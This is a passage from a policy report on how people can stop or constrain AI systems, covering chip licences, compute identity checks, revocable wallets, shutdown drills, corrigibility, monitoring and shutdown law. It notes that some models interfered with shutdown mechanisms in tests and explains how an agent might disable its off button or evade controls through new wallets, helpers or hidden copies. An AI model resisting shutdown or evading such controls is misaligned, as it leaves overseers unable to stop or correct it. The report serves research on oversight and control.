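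Each option helps with some of the six conditions for leverage and leaves others open.

| Option | Conditions it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that need a licence | Need, reach | Chips without the feature; knowing when to refuse |
| Identity checks by compute providers | No substitute, timely knowledge | Privately owned machines; people who rent on an agent's behalf |
| Wallets with limits | Need, will | Money the agent earns elsewhere |
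| Rehearsed shutdowns | Timely knowledge, will | Copies the operator does not control |
| Human fallbacks | Will | How to stop the system at all |
| Corrigibility | Makes need and no substitute unnecessary | Who notices the problem and gives the order |
| Monitoring | Timely knowledge | Any means of acting on a warning |

These options can limit harm by stopping a system sooner or by capping what it can do before anyone reacts, but they can't undo harm that has already happened.

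### Chips that need a licence

An ordinary GPU runs whatever its owner loads for as long as it has power and cooling. Some researchers have proposed chips that would also need a licence, a short message that only the licensor can sign. The chip would check the signature against a key built into it and keep its own record of time or use. A licence might let one particular chip run for seven days. If no new licence arrived by then, the chip would slow down or stop, even at an off-grid site with its own gas turbines.

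Unlike a power supply, which a utility has to decide to cut, a licence runs out unless someone renews it. This helps only if renewal depends on a meaningful check, such as a recent inspection. If software renewed every licence automatically, it would renew a dangerous system's licences too, and someone would again have to notice the harm and step in.

Longer licences give engineers more time to fix a breakdown in the licensor's computers, but they also give a dangerous system the same extra time to run after the licensor refuses to renew its chips' licences. If licences last seven days and chips renew them daily, engineers have six days to fix a breakdown before any chip stops, but a chip that is refused renewal also keeps running for at least six more days. If licences last 24 hours and chips renew them hourly, a refusal stops a chip within a day, but a breakdown lasting a day would stop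 every licensed chip in the world.

Barnett and colleagues gave chip-level controls the same low readiness rating as controls on consumer computers, far below the rating they gave switches that disable the chips in a whole data centre. Governments that want a switch soon would therefore do better to start with whole data centres.

Efforts to verify where chips are have advanced further than efforts to switch them off. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that they haven't been diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. The industry's trade association called its tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor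 of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it.

The strictest method in the bill has the chip signal its location. One way to do this is for a trusted server to send the chip a question and time the answer. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond and nothing is faster, so a reply that takes $t$ milliseconds limits the distance to

$$d \le 150\,t \text{ kilometres}.$$

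If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. This location check fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine.

The bill may require much less than this. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspection, but Rehman points out that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the rule. The quoted text covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, and it requires proof of location but not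 a way to stop the chip.

Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will require foreign "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use an NVIDIA tool that verifies the identity and location of its products for government audits. The tool would help officials find a site, but they would still need a way to shut it down.

Whoever signs the licences would have great power. A government could stop a rival country's hospitals and banks along with its AI developers, and a thief who stole the signing key could sell licences to anyone. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Several countries could share the power. If there were three and a licence needed all their signatures, any one country could stop the chips. If it needed only one signature, the chips would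 stop only if all three refused. If it needed two, stopping the chips or keeping them running would take two countries.

Buyers who distrusted the licensor would also have a reason to choose chips without the feature, such as those from China's Huawei. The chips people already own would keep working without a licence. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute will grow tenfold in two years. If every chip made in those two years needed a licence, chips that work without one would provide only a tenth of the total compute at the end. But that tenth would still be all the compute that existed at the start, apart from chips that had worn out. A dangerous system would need only enough compute to run, however small a share of the world's total that was.

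### Checking who rents the machines

A cloud company can find out who its customers are before it rents them chips, as banks have long had to do under "know your customer" rules. It would ask for an identity document or company registration, compare the name with a list of people it may not serve, and review the account again if a small customer suddenly wanted 500 GPUs. An AI agent without an owner would fail the first check unless a person vouched for it.

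The technology for checking customers' identities is mature, and banks and exchanges use it every day, but cloud companies' legal duty to use it is much less developed. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that train large AI models with dangerous cyber abilities. Some smaller services, such as the Automaton project's own cloud, have rented out servers without such checks.

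Identity checks work much better when companies share what they learn. In the earlier example of 20 hosts that each have a 90% chance of refusing an agent, the chance that all of them refuse is only 12%. Suppose they also use a shared warning list that has a 70% chance of naming the agent in time. The chance of keeping it out everywhere rises to

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.12 \approx 0.74.$$

If two of the 20 hosts ignore the list and keep relying on their own judgement, the figure falls to about 60%, so a few careless or unscrupulous companies can undo much of the others' work.

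A warning list would also give its keeper a lot of power. A government could add a newspaper it disliked, which might then lose its website and its AI tools. The list would therefore need a quick appeals process, though an agent's human helper could also use an appeal to gain time.

Even a perfect list does not stop a person from renting a server in their own name and giving the password to an AI agent, and the checks do not affect machines that people already own. Barnett and colleagues suggest publicity campaigns that ask people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. These might persuade someone who did not realise what they were helping, but not someone who was being paid well or threatened.

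### Wallets that someone can revoke

An operator can put an agent's money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds according to fixed rules, instead of giving the agent full control of a wallet. The rules might let the agent spend up to $25 a day, only at certain sellers, until the end of the month. The operator keeps a second key that can cancel the agent's permission at any time. People have used contracts like this on Ethereum for years, so this approach needs little new technology.

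The expiry date matters more than the cancel button, because the operator of an abandoned agent has stopped paying attention. With a limit of $25 a day and permission that lasts 30 days, the agent can spend at most

$$25 \times 30 = \$750$$

after its operator walks away. That would cover about a month of running costs for the agent with paid model access in the earlier example. The agent would then stop, as it would when a bank card expired.

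The limits apply only to the contract, so an agent can avoid them by creating a new wallet, which takes seconds, and asking its customers to pay into that one. To prevent this, sellers and hosts would have to refuse payments from any wallet without a responsible person behind it, much as sellers that use AP2 require a signed mandate. As long as x402 sellers accept any valid payment, a revocable wallet restrains only an agent that still depends on its operator's money.

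The operator could also name a substitute, such as an insurer or the hosting company, who can cancel the permission. The substitute might use this power to extort money from an honest business, or a thief might steal the substitute's key. A sensible contract would therefore let the substitute stop payments and return the money to its owner, but not spend it or raise the limit.

### Practising the shutdown

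On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth sent a flood of unwanted orders. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an emergency. They tried to diagnose the problem while the system kept trading, and made the losses worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly.

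Knight could have stopped every copy in seconds by disconnecting its servers, but it had no plan for which warning to act on, who could order a stop, or what to switch off first. A written procedure for an AI system would settle these questions, as well as how to check that every copy had stopped and whom to warn. Regular practice would show whether the list of servers was still complete and how long each step took.

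Large internet companies already rehearse failures, but usually to prove that a service keeps running. Facebook used to take whole data centres offline to make sure that others took over. For an AI system, a drill like that shows that cutting power to one site will not stop it. A shutdown drill has to test whether the whole system can be stopped, either by stopping every site at once or, to spare customers, by using a separate copy of the system.

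Drills also cover only what their designers thought of. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another, and its services went down for about six hours. Engineers could not use their normal tools, which relied on the same network, so some had to go to the data centres in person. The company wrote afterwards that its drills had helped it restart safely, but that it had never practised losing the network between its sites.

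Barnett and Scher listed emergency plans for AI projects and governments as an open research question in 2025. At least one real pause has happened since. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, limited the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most of its testing around 1 October.

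This shows that an organisation can stop its own systems and keep them off for weeks. But the decision was unusually easy for AISI, a public body with no customers waiting for the agents. A company that sells a round-the-clock AI service would find such a long pause much harder to accept.

### Keeping the skills to manage without AI

It is easier to decide to shut a system down when people can do its work themselves. In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Ireland's health service, which responded by switching off all its IT systems. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled many appointments and full recovery took about four months, but emergency care continued. Managers could order the shutdown because staff still knew how to work without computers.

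Skills like these can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The doctors were experienced and had used the AI for only a few months. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

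A fallback can be enough even if it replaces only part of the service. Suppose the hospital takes 300 X-rays a day, 100 of them urgent, and its remaining staff can read 180 without AI. They could read every urgent image on time for as long as the shutdown lasts, while the backlog of routine images would grow by 120 a day, reaching 1,680 after two weeks. The hospital could use these numbers to decide how long a shutdown it can tolerate and whether to hire another radiologist.

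To keep the numbers accurate, the hospital would have to practise working without AI. If it did this one day a month and staff read 40% fewer images on those days, it would lose about 1.3% of its yearly output. That is a small loss for the protection it gives, but a competing hospital that skipped the practice would avoid the loss and might never need the skills.

Regulators can remove this temptation by making everyone practise. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to have and test exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. However, a bank can comply by planning to move to another supplier's AI, which would help if one supplier failed but not if authorities had to switch off every model of the same kind. Regulators that want a fallback for that case would have to require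 one that uses no AI.

A fallback lowers the cost of a shutdown, so officials need to expect less harm before they order one. If fallbacks halved the $5.4 billion cost in the earlier example, a shutdown would be worthwhile when it could prevent more than $54 billion of harm, instead of $108 billion. But a fallback doesn't help officials find a copy of the AI on somebody else's computer.

### Systems that let people stop them

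Corrigibility would do the most to replace dependence, because a corrigible system stops when the right person tells it to, even if it has its own power supply. If such a system were running off a solar panel in a forgotten shed, the message would still have to reach it, but people could stop it without knowing where it was.

It is surprisingly hard to define what such a system should want. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent that picks whatever action gets the highest expected score. Suppose it expects a score of 100 for finishing its task. Its designers must decide what score it gets if someone presses the off button:

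- With a score of 0, the agent gains up to 100 by disabling the button.
- With a score of 150, it gains by getting people to press the button, for instance by doing something alarming.
- With a score of exactly 100, it has no reason to do either.

Matching the scores makes an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. The agent would install a software update that broke the button if the update helped it finish its task slightly faster. Soares and colleagues also want a corrigible agent to make any system it builds corrigible, which an indifferent agent has no reason to do. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

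Today's language models do not calculate a score in this way. Developers train them on examples and written principles, and the results are mostly good, although some models have occasionally interfered with a shutdown mechanism in simple tests. Testing can't rule out rare failures. If a model accepts shutdown in all of 1,000 tests, its developers can be 95% confident only that it resists less than 0.3% of the time. A company that ended a million agent sessions a day could see up to 3,000 cases of resistance daily. That limit assumes the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests.

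Corrigibility also raises the question of whom the system should obey. Someone who steals a corrigible model might be able to give it orders. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the weights can train it to ignore its developer, just as they can train away its refusals. Barnett and colleagues list two technical answers: models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. They give both their lowest readiness rating.

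An aligned system would need stopping only when it made an honest mistake. But nobody can yet show that a particular system is aligned well enough to do without an off switch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, "Alignment is not solved".

### Knowing what AI systems are doing

If people cannot rely on a system's goals, they have to watch what it does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers now commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, and block dangerous actions before they take effect.

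Monitoring is the most direct way available to get timely knowledge of what an AI system is doing, but it has become less dependable. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report on oversight that AISI published in May 2026, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. In the report, AISI warned that some of the most useful methods could become less effective as AI develops. AISI has since tracked the properties that monitoring relies on in its pre-release tests of new models. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

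A moderate decline in a monitor's detection rate can greatly increase the number of harmful actions it misses. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the monitor's detection rate falls from 95% to 70%, it misses 30 harmful actions a day instead of five. If it also wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, staff receive about 10,000 false alarms a day at either detection rate. That is too many to examine, so software would have to pause the suspicious actions automatically.

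Monitoring also requires access to the system. An operator can monitor its own servers, and a cloud company might see some of what its customers run. Nobody monitors a downloaded model on a private computer unless the owner chooses to. Even perfect monitoring produces only a warning, and someone still needs a way to act on it.

### What the law requires

The clearest existing duty to be able to stop software comes from finance. EU Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. They must also be able to tell which algorithm sent each order. These requirements address reach and timely knowledge, but the kill functionality cannot undo trades that have already gone through.

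The EU's AI Act has a broader rule. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let the people overseeing them interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The rule does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed in 2026, postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rule would give the switch to the organisation using the system, and would not require anyone to be able to stop every copy of the underlying model.

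Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use by those who already have it. The developer of a closed model could do this by ending access. If Moonshot received such a request for Kimi K3, it could stop offering the model in Europe, but it could not disable copies that had already been downloaded.

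California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as covering only copies under the developer's control, and it required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The law that California passed in 2025 instead requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not include a general requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

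One possible substitute is a "kill switch" law, which members of Congress have proposed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

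American companies have made voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to be able to shut down a model within a set time or to practise doing so. An auditor could still ask for a shutdown drill as evidence that the controls work.

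The earlier Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024, are stricter in one respect. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. However, the commitments do not set out how the companies would switch off a model that customers already use.

### Auditing one sentence

Safety plans often contain a promise such as "If the model misbehaves, we will cut off its access." Whether this promise means anything depends on which access would be cut off and who would do it.

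Two hypothetical developers make this promise. The first runs a closed model in its own two data centres, and a cloud company offers the same model from a third. Businesses use the model for agents that pay their invoices. The second developer has released its model's weights. A stranger has built an agent on that model, given it a wallet with $1,500 in USDC, and lost interest. The agent spends $760 a month renting a small server and buying access to the model from a company that hosts it.

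| Question | Closed model in data centres | Open-weight agent with a wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Which input do people cut? | Compute | The server, access to a hosted model, or money |
| Who cuts it? | The developer at two sites, the cloud company at the third | The hosting company, the model's host or Circle, but not the developer |
| What substitutes exist? | The third site, until the cloud company acts | Other hosts, other copies of the model, other currencies |
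| Does the cut reach every copy? | Yes, if the list of sites is complete and nobody has stolen the weights | Nobody can know |
| How soon does it work? | 85 minutes in the last drill | Within minutes at one host; up to 59 days if nobody acts |
| What does it cost? | Customers cannot pay invoices unless they have a fallback | Very little, since hardly anyone relies on the agent |

In the first developer's drill, staff took 10 minutes to notice a planted fault and another 30 to decide on a shutdown. They then stopped their own two sites in 5 minutes, but the cloud company took 45 to stop the third. If a real fault caused 20 wrong payments a minute across all three sites, about 800 would go out before the decision, and more until the third site stopped. A developer that wanted to keep the total below 500 would have to stop everything within 25 minutes. It could let an automatic limit suspend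 payments before anyone decides, and agree in advance with the cloud company that it will act on a single phone call.

The promise is then worth something, and the developer can state it precisely: "If our monitor detects wrong payments, we and our cloud partner will stop every copy within 25 minutes." It should treat the claim as expired if any of these things happens:

- A drill takes longer than 25 minutes, or the monitor misses a planted fault.
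- The model answers a test question after all three sites have reported that it is off.
- Someone finds a copy of the weights outside the three sites.
- Large customers say they could no longer manage a day without the model.

The second developer's promise is false from the start, because the developer supplies nothing that the agent needs. Other people can act, but only against the parts of the agent they know about. The hosting company can switch off the server within minutes of a complaint, though the agent may have a copy elsewhere. Circle can freeze the USDC, but a server and model access that the agent has paid for in advance would keep working until the prepaid time ran out. If nobody does anything and the agent earns nothing, its money lasts

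$$\frac{1{,}500}{760} \times 30 \approx 59 \text{ days}.$$

If the stranger had used a contract with a $25 daily limit and permission that expired after 30 days, the agent would have stopped about a month sooner.

Anyone can test part of this claim, because the blockchain is public. A new payment from the wallet after the host has closed the server suggests that someone or something else has the key, most likely another copy of the agent. A lack of payments proves little, because a copy could be using a different wallet. If the wallet's income covers $760 for a month without deposits from a sponsor, people can no longer assume that the agent will stop when its first $1,500 is gone.

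The developer could replace its promise with a true one: "We cannot cut off downloaded copies, but we will help hosts identify them, and we will not release the next model's weights until we have tested what it could do when strangers run it."
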